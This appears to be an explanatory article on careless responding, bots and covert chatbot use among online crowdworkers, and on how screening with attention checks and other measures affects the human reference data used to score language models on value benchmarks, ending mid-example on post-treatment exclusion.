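# Inattention, bots, fraud and covert language model use among online crowdworkers

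## How paid online answers become the human side of a value benchmark

Crowdworkers are people paid small sums to answer surveys or label data through an online platform. Psychologists use them because they are quick and cheap to recruit, and so do the people who build and test language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of what researchers know about ordinary moral judgment comes from crowdworkers. Researchers also often test whether a language model shares human values by comparing its answers with crowdworkers' answers.

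Some of those answers are bad. A worker may click through without reading or submit a chatbot's answer, or a script may fill in the form. Bad answers are a nuisance in any survey, but when researchers compare models with people, they become part of what the researchers treat as the truth.

### How crowdwork runs

Every platform works in much the same way. A requester, the researcher or company that wants the work done, posts a task, sets a price and chooses entry filters. Workers who meet the filters can see the task and accept it. The requester reviews the work they submit, and the platform pays them if it is approved. Workers usually get nothing for rejected work. In survey research, the task is often only a link to a questionnaire on another site, and the worker returns with a code to show that they finished it.

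Some filters use what workers report about themselves, such as age or country, and others use their work record. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a requester would typically admit only workers with an approval rate of 95% and at least 100 completed tasks, which is how *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* defines a standard MTurk sample.

An approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks, though. MTurk approved work automatically if the requester took no action within 30 days, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Prolific, a rival platform, advises researchers to consider approving people who made some effort but gave poor data, and then to exclude their data from the analysis. This is fair to the worker, but it means that researchers may not have used an approved submission.

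### The three platforms

MTurk opened in 2005 and grew into a general marketplace for small online jobs, including surveys, content moderation and labelling training data. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it once had more than 500,000 registered workers. Kauffman, who relied on the platform as a full-time job, describes the work as typically underpaid. Amazon closed MTurk to new customers in July 2026 and shut it down on September 30. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) noted that Amazon gave no specific reason. Researchers can no longer collect new answers there, but they can still score models against the old ones in published datasets.

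Prolific, a London-based company started in 2014, focuses on research participants. It says it verifies identities through an outside service, runs more than 110 checks on response quality and possible language model use, and offers researchers over 300 filters. Researchers must pay participants at least £6 or $8 an hour. New participants answer a long list of profile questions without learning which answers will matter to a later study, so it is harder for them to lie to get into a particular study. But Prolific cannot see what people enter into an external questionnaire, so researchers have to inspect those answers themselves.

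CloudResearch, originally called TurkPrime, began by offering research tools that ran on top of MTurk. It assessed about 165,000 MTurk workers and blocked about 65,000 of them, roughly four in ten, for low-quality data. Its co-founder Jonathan Robinson dates MTurk's quality crisis to 2018 and writes in *Sunsetting the MTurk Toolkit* that fraud eventually became so bad that the company could no longer vouch for the marketplace in good faith. Robinson has a commercial interest in saying so, because CloudResearch now recruits from its own panel, Connect AI, but the number of researchers running studies through the toolkit each day had also fallen from thousands to single digits. CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) advertises that the panel ranked first for response quality among nine online samples in a study published in July 2026. The preprint *Representativeness and Response Validity Across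 Nine Opt-In Online Samples* reports a comparison of that kind with 13,053 participants. It measures how well samples represent the population separately from how attentive and honest participants are, and a panel can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### From answers to a score

A value benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure how closely a model's judgments match people's. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations mostly test whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios.

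A value benchmark needs items, human answers, model answers and a rule for comparing them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple example. One item describes a person who closes the elevator door before an elderly neighbour can get in. People recruited through Prolific rated the act on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and their average was −2.36. The researchers then gave several language models the same instructions, a few scenarios with ratings attached as examples, and the new scenario to rate. They repeated each query ten times and averaged the ratings. The average for GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, was −3.47.

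The collected human answers form the human reference, and the agreement score measures how close the model comes to it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review, shows that researchers have many such scores to choose from. Two of them are enough for most purposes here.

The correlation of item means, written r, starts from one average per item for the people and one for the model. It measures how closely the two sets of averages rise and fall together. To compute it, express each average as a deviation from the mean over all items, multiply the human and model deviations item by item, and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the two sums of squared deviations multiplied together. The result runs from −1 to 1. Take three items on which both sets of averages happen to centre on zero, so that each average is already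 a deviation:

- Human means: −3, 0, 3. Model means: −4, 1, 3.
- Sum of products: 12 + 0 + 9 = 21. Sums of squares: 18 and 26.
- r = 21 / √(18 × 26) = 0.97.

Halving all the model's means, to −2, 0.5 and 1.5, leaves r at 0.97, and so does adding half a point to each. A high correlation therefore doesn't show whether the model's ratings are the right size. It also doesn't reflect disagreement among people, because it uses only the average rating for each item.

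The total variation distance compares whole distributions of answers to one item. For each answer option, take the share of people who chose it and the share of the model's answers that fell on it. Add up the absolute differences and halve the sum. Suppose the options are "wrong", "not sure" and "fine":

- People: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2. Model: 0.8, 0.2, 0.0.
- Absolute differences: 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6.
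- Total variation distance: 0.6 / 2 = 0.3.

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. A distance of 0.3 here means that 30% of the model's answers would have to move to another option to match the human split. The agreement score is one minus the distance, or 0.7.

A model can match the mean human rating exactly and still have the largest possible total variation distance from the human ratings, which is 1. For example, if half of a sample rates an act −4 and the other half +4, the human mean is 0, and a model that always answers 0 produces this result. The elevator item is a milder case. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.78 among the people and 0.19 across the ten answers from GPT-4o-mini.

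### A correlation of .95

The best-known result of this kind is in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023). Dillion, Tandon and colleagues collected moral scenarios from five published papers, with acts ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. They showed GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, 16 scenarios as examples and had it rate the other 464. Its ratings correlated at .95 with the average human ratings. Within one of the five datasets, the correlation stayed above .93 for both genders and every age group. The researchers also checked for leakage, the possibility that the model had memorised the scenarios and their ratings from its training text.

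They called the finding an anecdote and pointed to items the model got wrong. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. They also warned that a language model can stand in for only one participant, because it tends to reduce many people's views to one typical opinion.

The five source papers appeared between 2015 and 2022, and ChatGPT reached the public at the end of November 2022. The raters therefore answered before most people had a chatbot to consult, so this human reference is less likely to contain model-written answers than almost any collected since. It could still contain careless answers. Dillion and colleagues cite the five papers but do not describe the raters or how the original researchers screened them.

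Later work has challenged the correlation itself. Matthew Grizzard, a co-author of one of the five source papers, led a comparison of two OpenAI models, including the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues used, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people did, and this kind of exaggeration barely changes a correlation. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations, while the human averages took 57 different values.

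Schröder and colleagues changed a word or two in each of 30 scenarios to shift the meaning while keeping the text nearly the same. For example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific and dropped 26 who failed an attention check, a question with a known correct answer used to identify people who are not reading. The remaining 374 rated either the original or the altered items.

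The four models' answers correlated with people's at .97 to .99 on the original wording, but at .46 to .64 on the altered wording. People's average for the prisoner campaign dropped from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81.

The four models are old now, and stronger ones may well catch the altered words. The choice of items is a more lasting reason for caution about the .95. In the original wording, all 30 human averages lie either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A rule that gave +1 to every good deed and −1 to every bad one would correlate with those averages at about .99, as high as the best of the models. After the rewording, 28 of the 30 human averages fall within two points of zero, and telling good from bad is no longer enough. The full set of 464 scenarios probably has more middling cases than this subset of 30, but a large part of a correlation of .95 can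 still come from items on which hardly anyone would disagree.

Schröder and colleagues published these newer ratings in 2025, when any participant could have consulted a chatbot. Nothing in their data suggests that many did. On the altered items, the human averages moved far from the models' averages, and copied answers would have kept them close. But researchers now have to ask whether participants used a chatbot each time they collect new human ratings, which was hardly a concern for the older ratings that Dillion and colleagues used.

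### Four sources of bad answers

Researchers tend to blame all bad survey data on "bots". In *Bots, Cyborgs, Zombies, and Humans*, Robinson describes a researcher who hid an instruction in a survey using white text that software could read and people could not. A few respondents followed it, and she concluded that they were bots. Robinson thinks they were more likely people using an AI tool to help with the survey. The difference matters because people using chatbots require different countermeasures from programs running on their own.

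It is useful to distinguish four sources of unreliable answers. Careless respondents belong to the intended population but do not pay enough attention to the questions. They may fail attention checks, finish too fast or contradict themselves. Scripted bots fill in forms by fixed rules or at random, and they tend to leave nonsense in text boxes and send near-identical submissions. People who misrepresent themselves may read every word and answer consistently, so researchers need other evidence to detect them, such as an internet address from the wrong country or an implausible life story. Language models produce fluent, coherent answers that can pass the checks designed to catch careless respondents, whether a worker copies out a single reply or an AI agent built on such a model completes the whole survey alone.

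These problems also affect the agreement score in different ways. Random clicking by careless people or scripts adds disagreement that the population does not have, which usually makes a model look less human than it is. Answers written by a language model make the human reference more similar to the models under test, so those models look more human. People from outside the intended population can shift the score either way, depending on what they believe. Screening only for inattention will remove much of the noise but may leave the model-written answers in. If it does, the agreement score will rise both because there is less noise and because model-written answers make up a larger share of the remaining data.

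## Careless responding: its forms, its measures and how common it is

Psychologists knew about careless responding from paper questionnaires, long before anyone recruited participants online. It differs from lying in that someone who exaggerates their donations to charity to look generous has read the question, whereas a careless person has hardly taken it in. *More than just noise*, a paper from May 2026, makes the same distinction. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* counts people who skip the reading on purpose as well as people whose minds wander, but not people who fake symptoms of an illness.

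### The main forms

Some careless respondents click at random, or try to. But people are bad at producing random sequences, and many careless answers follow a pattern such as 1-2-3-4-5 or 5-1-5-1 down the page. Others straight-line, giving the same answer to every item. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* explains that random answers can weaken the correlations between items, while identical answers can strengthen them. It is therefore hard to predict which way a mix of careless respondents will shift a result.

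Agreeing with everything is harder to detect, because the person may move between "agree" and "strongly agree" and so avoid a long run of identical answers. Pairs of contradictory statements reveal it. Kay (2025) gave 27 such pairs, for example "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", to 100 people on CloudResearch's Connect panel, 100 on Prolific, and two MTurk samples of 400 and 600. Attentive people who agree with one statement tend to disagree with the other, so the answers should correlate negatively. Most pairs correlated negatively on Connect and Prolific, but more than 96% correlated positively on MTurk.

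A positive correlation appears when some people agree with both statements and others agree with neither. Agreeing with everything has this effect, and so does straight-lining, if different people settle on different points of the scale. Random clicking cannot explain the positive correlations, because it would only pull them towards zero.

Careless responding can also be partial. Some people read the instructions and the first few items, form an idea of what the survey is about, and answer the rest from that idea. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* links this habit to wrong answers on negatively worded items, because people expect statements to be positive and miss the "not". Someone reading this way could easily have missed the one or two words that Schröder and colleagues changed in the scenarios.

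Finally, people who mostly pay attention have lapses. They may read 45 items properly and then click through the next five while answering a text message. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* defines insufficient effort responding to include carelessness during any part of a survey. Most of the measures below are much better at finding people who are careless throughout.

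### What researchers can compute afterwards

Researchers can plant attention checks in a survey or look for signs of carelessness in the ordinary answers and recorded times. The second approach adds no questions, and it also works on old datasets if they include each person's answers and not just average ratings.

**Response time.** Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, describe a common cut-off of two seconds per item. The researcher flags a 20-item page if a person finishes it in under 40 seconds, and the person's score is the number of flagged pages. For short items, a cut-off of 1.5 seconds may be enough. Timing each page works better than timing the whole survey, because a person who rushes through most of the survey and then takes a phone call can end up with an ordinary total. Neither method catches people who answer slowly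 while watching television. The cut-offs assume items are about a sentence long, so a paragraph-long moral scenario needs a longer cut-off.

The **longest run** measure counts the longest unbroken run of identical answers. *Careless responding in crowdsourced alcohol research* (Jones, Earnest and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that flags any run longer than half the items on the scale. The answers 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 3, 3, 2, 3 contain a run of five out of eleven, just under half, so the rule doesn't flag them. The measure misses random and zigzag answers, and a single different answer breaks a run.

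The standard deviation of a person's own answers detects repetitive responding more reliably than the longest run of identical answers. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone answers "strongly disagree" (1) to 20 items in a row, so the standard deviation is 0. Changing one answer to "disagree" (2) breaks the run but raises the standard deviation only to 0.22. Alternating between the two options raises it to 0.51, still far below the maximum of 2.05 for 20 items on a five-point scale. Random answers vary a lot, so this measure doesn't detect them either.

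Both measures can also flag attentive people if all the items point the same way. Someone who reads every word and rates ten cruel acts as extremely unethical has the longest possible run of identical answers and no variation.

Consistency measures compare a person's answers to pairs of items that mean nearly the same thing or opposite things. Bowling and colleagues leave these measures out of their advice for short surveys because they require many pairs. In surveys with enough pairs, they detect people who answer at random or agree with everything, but they can miss straight-liners.

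Suppose a page has ten items on a scale from 1 to 5, and items 6 to 10 state the opposite of items 1 to 5 in the same order. To compare a pair, subtract the second answer from 6, which reverses the scale, and take the gap between the result and the first answer. An attentive person should have small gaps. Two careless people might produce these results:

| Answers to items 1–10 | Longest run | Average gap |
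|---|---|---|
| 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 5 3 1 4 1 3 5 4 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The first person has the longest possible run of identical answers but a perfect consistency score, because a 3 is still a 3 after reverse-scoring. The second has the shortest possible run, but their average gap of 1.6 is exactly what random answers produce over many pairs. A researcher who used only one of the measures would keep one of these people in the sample.

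**Mahalanobis distance.** This measure looks at all of a person's answers together:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x lists one person's answers, and m lists the sample's average answer to each item. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each item varies and how strongly each pair varies together. D² measures how far the person's answers are from the average pattern, and it gives more weight to deviations that go against the way the items usually vary together.

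For two items that correlate at 0.8, the formula becomes D² = (a² − 2 × 0.8 × ab + b²) / (1 − 0.8²), where a and b are the two answers, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

- A person at 1.5 on both items: D² = (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5.
- A person at 1.5 on one and −1.5 on the other: D² = (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5.

Each answer is equally far from its own average in both cases, but the second combination is much rarer. If the answers followed a normal distribution, only one person in a thousand would score above 13.8.

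The measure can miss a person who chooses the midpoint throughout, because the midpoint is often close to the average. An honest person with an unusual combination of moral views can get a high score, so removing everyone above a cut-off may delete real minority opinions. The measure also depends on most of the sample being attentive, since both m and S are calculated from the sample. In Kay's MTurk data, contradictory items were positively correlated, so an attentive person who agreed with one and disagreed with the other would have gone against the pattern.

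No single measure catches every form of careless responding, so reviews recommend combining several. *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) makes separate recommendations for different levels of screening.

### How many people answer carelessly

The usual starting point is *Identifying careless responses in survey data* (2012) by Meade and Craig, who classed about 10 to 12% of undergraduates completing a long online survey for course credit as careless. Bowling and colleagues, citing that work, estimate that 5 to 15% of responses show notable carelessness and that far more people are careless for part of a survey.

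Jones and colleagues pooled 48 studies of alcohol use among crowdworkers, most of them run on MTurk. On average, the studies identified 11.7% of participants as careless (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 16.5%). This average was sensitive to the analysis, falling to 8.9% without three outlying studies and rising to 18.6% after a correction for results that seemed to be missing from the literature. Sampling chance could not explain 99.7% of the variation between studies.

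Some of the individual studies show how far apart the results were:

- Blackwell and colleagues (2020) asked 812 people on Prolific when they had last flown to Mars. Four gave a wrong answer, or 0.5%.
- Wardell and colleagues (2020) excluded 2 of 402 people on Prolific, also 0.5%. To be excluded, a person had to fail at least two of four attention checks and finish in under 20 minutes.
- Weiss and colleagues (2020) put four questions to 1,647 MTurk workers, testing comprehension as well as attention, and classed 899 of them as careless, or 55%.

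After removing outliers, Jones and colleagues found an average careless responding rate of 10.9% on MTurk and 5.2% on other platforms. The difference was statistically significant only with the outliers removed.

Many researchers do not check for careless responding. Only 51 of the 96 alcohol studies that Jones and colleagues identified had measured it. *Practices in Data-Quality Evaluation* examined 3,298 psychology articles from 2022 that used online questionnaires. It found that 55% reported no check on data quality and another 24% reported only one.

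### Five samples, one survey

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same survey to adults in the United States from five sources, which makes differences easier to interpret than when each study uses its own survey. No platform funded the study. They analysed 500 people from MTurk, 505 from CloudResearch's MTurk toolkit, 496 from Prolific, 575 from panels arranged by the survey company Qualtrics, and 555 students who took part for course credit through the SONA system. MTurk, CloudResearch and Prolific participants received $0.96 for a survey meant to take eight minutes. On those three platforms, the researchers admitted only people with at least 100 completed surveys and an approval rate of 95%.

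The survey had 106 items and a 75-second video. Five of the items were attention checks: recalling a colour named in the consent form, leaving a text box empty, choosing "strongly agree" when told to, not claiming a kind of colour blindness that does not exist, and multiplying 3 by 4.

Respondents counted as high-quality only if they failed at most one of the five, took more than three minutes, and either left the final comment box blank or wrote something meaningful in it. Their worker ID, internet address and location also each had to be unique in the sample, though students were exempt from the address and location rules because they shared a campus. Anyone who said at the end of the survey that the researchers should treat their data as low-quality did not count either.

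| | MTurk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "strongly agree" as told | 93.8% | 97.0% | 98.4% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Recalled the colour | 75.8% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| Took more than 3 minutes | 82.6% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| Had a location of their own | 53.4% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% | – |
| Called their own data good | 54.4% | 79.8% | 85.9% | 85.4% | 77.1% |
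| **High-quality overall** | 26.4% | 62.0% | 67.9% | 53.2% | 52.8% |
| **Cost per high-quality respondent** | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 | $0 |

The students cost nothing, but recruiting them took 14 weeks, while the paid samples took days.

The overall figure includes problems other than carelessness. Nearly half of the MTurk sample shared a location with someone else, which is a sign of possible fraud but only weak evidence of inattention. Many students lost points because they had opened the survey, quit and started again, which left duplicate IDs.

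Other results in the same data do suggest a real difference in attention between MTurk and Prolific. The survey showed each person one of three videos and later asked them to pick its description. On MTurk 52% chose correctly, compared with 83% on Prolific and the 33% expected from guessing. If everyone who had not followed the video guessed, about 28% of the MTurk sample and 75% of the Prolific sample had followed it.

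Answers were also less consistent on MTurk. The survey asked twice, 21 questions apart, whether the government should invest in green energy. The two answers correlated at .54 on MTurk, .69 among students and .87 or .88 elsewhere. Douglas and colleagues also computed Cronbach's alpha for five personality traits. Alpha rises towards 1 as people answer a scale's items more consistently. It ranged from .65 to .75 on MTurk and from .74 to .92 in the other samples. Half the items for each trait were reversed, so straight-lining or agreeing with everything could not raise alpha as it can when all the items are worded in the same direction.

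MTurk has since closed, and the mix of people on the other platforms changes. Douglas and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison regularly, and researchers who do so now also have to account for AI agents that complete whole surveys.

### Why the estimates range so widely

Much of the range comes from the choice of measure and cut-off. Among the same 500 MTurk workers, 1.6% failed the multiplication question, 6% failed to choose "strongly agree", 17% finished in under three minutes, 24% could not recall the colour, and 74% fell short of the full standard. A researcher could report any of these figures as the share of bad respondents. The three-minute minimum was lenient, because it allowed about one second per item after the video, and Douglas and colleagues point out that some of their items take longer than that to read. Allowing two seconds per item would have raised the minimum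 to 287 seconds.

Occasional lapses make the cut-off matter even more. If everyone in a sample misses one item in twenty at random, 19% will fail at least one of four attention checks, but only 1.4% will fail two or more. The estimate of how many people are careless therefore changes more than tenfold with the cut-off, even though everyone is equally careless. This may be why Jones and colleagues found that studies with more check items identified more careless people, while using several kinds of measure made no clear difference.

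Longer surveys should also produce more careless responding, because people tire. Bowling and colleagues recommend shorter surveys for this reason. Jones and colleagues found no effect of length, but only 16 of their studies reported it, and those surveys lasted between 5 and 32 minutes. Most of the studies also did not state where in the survey the checks came, and an early check cannot detect someone who loses interest halfway through.

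How workers were filtered beforehand also affects the estimates. Kay found that recruiting only MTurk workers with high productivity and reputation did not fix the contradictory answers. In the alcohol studies, MTurk samples had similar rates of carelessness whether or not the researchers reported such a filter. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* also points out that approval rates are weak evidence of attention, because academic researchers usually pay careless workers too.

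Vetting workers directly seems to do more. In the comparison by Douglas and colleagues, the CloudResearch participants were also MTurk workers, with the same pay and minimum record as the others, but they came from CloudResearch's approved list. CloudResearch blocks duplicate internet addresses and suspicious locations, which automatically accounts for part of their lead in the overall figure. But those blocks do not directly test attention, and 82% of the vetted workers identified their video, compared with 52% of the others.

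## Attention checks: what they catch, what they miss and whom they remove

Researchers often use attention checks to screen out careless respondents. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of the 139 articles published in a leading psychology journal in 2019 used them to exclude participants. But some attentive people fail these checks and some careless people pass, and those who fail are not a random selection from the sample.

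### Four types of check

A directed-answer item is an instruction to choose a particular option, so anyone who reads it can pass. In an example from Lundmark and colleagues, people must select "Slightly disagree" on an agreement scale, supposedly to confirm that their computer is working properly.

An instructional manipulation check hides an instruction in a block of text. In one version, a long paragraph seems to ask which activities people do most often. Partway through, it tells them to ignore the list of activities, select only the last option, "Other", and write in the text box that they read the instructions. People who skim down to the list will tick "Watching television" or "Cooking food" and fail.

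A bogus item is a statement that nobody could truthfully agree with. Meade and Craig's 2012 study of careless responding among students used "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Such an item catches people who agree with everything but misses those who disagree with everything.

A factual check is a question about material the person has just read. In one experiment, people read about referral bonuses for an email service, then answered a question about who had sent the invitations, which was the reader in some versions and a friend in others. Researchers call a factual check a manipulation check when it covers the part of the text that they varied between groups. Factual checks test directly whether people took in the material, but the answers also depend on memory and comprehension.

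### The 2009 experiments

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko introduced the hidden instruction in *Instructional manipulation checks* (2009) to detect satisficing, which means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. They first tried it on paper. Of 87 students who were not considering a psychology degree, 28.7% failed, compared with 17.5% of 336 who were considering one and 14.0% of 57 who were not considering one but had a supervisor present.

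In their first full study, 213 people at New York University imagined lying on a hot beach while a friend went to buy them a soda, and stated the most they would pay. Half read that the seller was a "run-down grocery store", and the other half that it was a "fancy resort". Earlier research had found that people will pay more at the resort, but someone who skims the text can easily miss the few words that differ. The check came after this task and a similar one, and 46% failed it.

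| Average price offered | Grocery store | Resort |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | $2.05 | $3.04 |
| Failed the check | $3.05 | $2.43 |

The seller had no significant effect in the full sample. Among people who passed the attention check, the resort price was significantly higher, while the difference among those who failed was not significant. Oppenheimer and colleagues concluded that removing people who fail can make an experiment more sensitive.

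The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table, because a direct test of the difference in effect between the two groups was not significant (p = .125). The prices given by people who failed had about seven times the variance of the others, so part of the benefit of excluding them may be specific to questions where people can type any amount. A moral rating from −4 to +4 leaves less room for extreme answers, so excluding the same people would probably reduce noise by less.

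The second study put the check at the start and made people repeat it until they passed. Of 144 participants, 50 failed at first, but all of them passed by the fifth attempt. These 50 then offered $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the grocery store, close to the $2.96 and $2.02 offered by people who had passed immediately. This suggests that the wording influences people who fail as it does anyone else, once they read it. Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore recommend using the check early and letting people try again, which also keeps everyone in the sample. But the study had no control group that took the early check only once, so it cannot show how much the repetition helped.

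### A check as a diagnostic test

A medical test can miss sick people and raise false alarms about healthy ones. The same three measures that describe its accuracy also apply to an attention check:

- Sensitivity is the share of careless people who fail the check.
- The false-positive rate is the share of attentive people who fail it.
- The positive predictive value is the share of people who fail who really are careless.

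Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents are careless, and a check has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 60 careless people and 45 of the 900 attentive ones, so its positive predictive value is 60 / 105 = 57%. Excluding everyone flagged leaves 895 people, 40 of whom are careless. This reduces the careless share from 10% to 4.5% but also removes 45 attentive respondents.

The same check gives very different results in better or worse samples:

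| Careless people per 1,000 | Flagged | Careless share of those flagged | Careless share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 105 | 57% | 4.5% |
| 400 | 270 | 89% | 22% |

When few participants are careless, most of the people flagged by an attention check are attentive. In a sample with many careless participants, nearly everyone flagged is careless, but so are many of those who pass. The failure rate is also a poor estimate of the share of careless participants, since it is about 6% when 2% are careless and 27% when 40% are.

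The 60% and 5% are invented. Researchers rarely know the true figures for a check, because that requires knowing who was careless. Sensitivity can also be much lower for some kinds of bad respondent. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Kennedy and colleagues in which 84% of "bogus" respondents passed traditional attention checks, which implies a sensitivity of 16%. But that category can include people who were ineligible for the survey, and they may have read every question.

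### Why attentive people fail

Some people fail attention checks on purpose, usually after reading the instruction. In *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, Silber reports that 61% of those who failed a directed-answer item seemed to have done so deliberately. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying, and more people passed when the survey gave an understandable reason for the request.

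Others have a good reason for an apparently impossible answer. When Curran and Hauser (2019) asked people to talk through bogus items aloud, they occasionally gave valid justifications for the "wrong" response, far more often on some items than on others. Brief lapses also cause failures, but someone who has one can still provide good data overall, as the psychologist Justin Sulik points out in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (Association for Psychological Science).

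### Whether passing predicts good data

People who fail attention checks tend to give worse answers elsewhere in the survey. *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* (Gummer, Roßmann and Silber, 2021) found more straightlining, speeding and inconsistent answers among people who failed directed-answer items. But excluding them did not change the results of the substantive analyses.

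CloudResearch, which sells vetted samples, reports that people who failed at least two of four checks claimed rare behaviours, such as recent scuba diving, at implausibly high rates. This test is partly circular because the checks were designed to catch people who agree with almost everything, and such people will also claim rare behaviours.

Lundmark and colleagues provide a much larger test, with 194,433 respondents in 66 data collections between 2015 and 2019. The data come from four laboratories that were replicating newly discovered experimental effects. The attention check was failed by 40% of respondents, and the average effect was .02 among them, .06 among those who passed and .05 in the full sample. If completely inattentive people show no effect, the .02 is what we would expect if about a third of those who failed had been as attentive as those who passed.

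Excluding participants who failed made little difference to the conclusions. Of the 66 effects, 57 were significant in the full sample and 57 among those who passed, with two effects gaining significance and two losing it. This is partly because the average effect grew by only about 20%, while removing 40% of a sample increases the standard error (the uncertainty of the estimate) by about 29% if the remaining answers are just as noisy.

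Different checks also flag different people. In Douglas and colleagues' MTurk sample, far more people forgot the colour named in the consent form than failed to multiply 3 by 4, so most who forgot the colour must have multiplied correctly.

Blatte and Schaffner studied a large American political survey after the polling company YouGov had removed people for speeding, straightlining and nonsense answers. They looked for respondents who supported both always allowing abortion and banning it in all circumstances, or both more and fewer police. In 2020 and 2022, 5 or 6% of the remaining sample made each contradiction. About 2% made both, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the two were unrelated. Some people are therefore careless repeatedly, but most who contradicted themselves did so only once, and a single check elsewhere in the survey could easily have missed them.

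### How practised workers learn the checks

Regular crowdworkers see the same kinds of check repeatedly. In *Attentive Turkers*, Hauser and Schwarz (2016) found that MTurk workers passed hidden-instruction checks more often than university students. The workers also did better on unfamiliar checks and responded more strongly to a small change in wording. At that time, experience seemed to have taught them to read instructions carefully, not just to recognise familiar checks.

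By 2023, passing a simple check on MTurk had become weaker evidence of attention. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, MTurk workers were more likely than students to choose "strongly agree" when told to, but they answered a repeated question about green energy less consistently. Kay adds that some careless respondents vary their answers to avoid being flagged.

One response is to use checks that are harder to recognise. The Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders* describes an open database of more than 660 items, including scales designed to blend in with ordinary questions. Xu and Malkin (2026) note in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that language models can also answer typical attention checks, arguably better than people can.

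### Whose values exclusion removes

According to Blatte and Schaffner's summary, *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, 2014) found that young, Black, male and less educated respondents were more likely to fail attention checks. In Blatte and Schaffner's own data, respondents who contradicted themselves were also younger and less likely to be white or have a degree. Excluding people who fail therefore gives more weight to the values of older, white and more educated respondents.

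Suppose 30% of a sample has no degree, and 70% of these non-graduates consider an act wrong, compared with 40% of graduates. In the full sample, 49% call it wrong. If 40% of non-graduates and 20% of graduates fail an attention check and are removed, non-graduates make up only 24% of those who remain, and the share calling the act wrong falls to 47%. The shift is small even though non-graduates fail at twice the rate of graduates, but it moves the results toward the graduates' answers on every item where the two groups disagree.

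Weighting the remaining answers can restore the original 30%. But it assumes that the non-graduates who passed have the same views as those who failed, and researchers cannot test this if they delete the answers of those who failed.

Keeping every respondent also causes problems. Li (2022) describes research in which ignoring inattention gave a biased picture of political attitudes and behaviour. Estimates for small groups are especially vulnerable, because a careless respondent can claim membership with a single click. Suppose 100 of 10,000 respondents belong to a minority and another 200 answer a yes-or-no question about membership at random. About 100 of the 200 will claim to belong, so about half of the apparent minority will be false.

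Blatte and Schaffner found a possible case of this among the 839 people who identified as transgender in the 2022 survey. Of these, 29% had contradicted themselves at least once, three times the rate in the full sample. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 59 points among the transgender respondents who reported voting in 2020, and by 69 points when those who had contradicted themselves were removed. Some of the people removed may really have been transgender, so the 69-point figure is not necessarily correct.

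### Checks that come after a treatment

Excluding people can do more serious damage in an experiment, where researchers randomly assign participants to different texts so that the groups are alike on average. If the text affects who passes a later check, dropping those who fail makes the groups different. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers often introduce this kind of error without noticing.

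Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove with a small example that equal failure rates do not solve the problem. Applied to a moral survey, it might work like this. Participants read text A or text B and then judge an act. The text has no effect on anyone's judgment, and the sample contains three types of people in equal numbers:

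| Judgment after either text | Check after text A | Check after text B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Fails | Passes |
| Fine | Passes | Fails |
| Fine | Passes | Passes |

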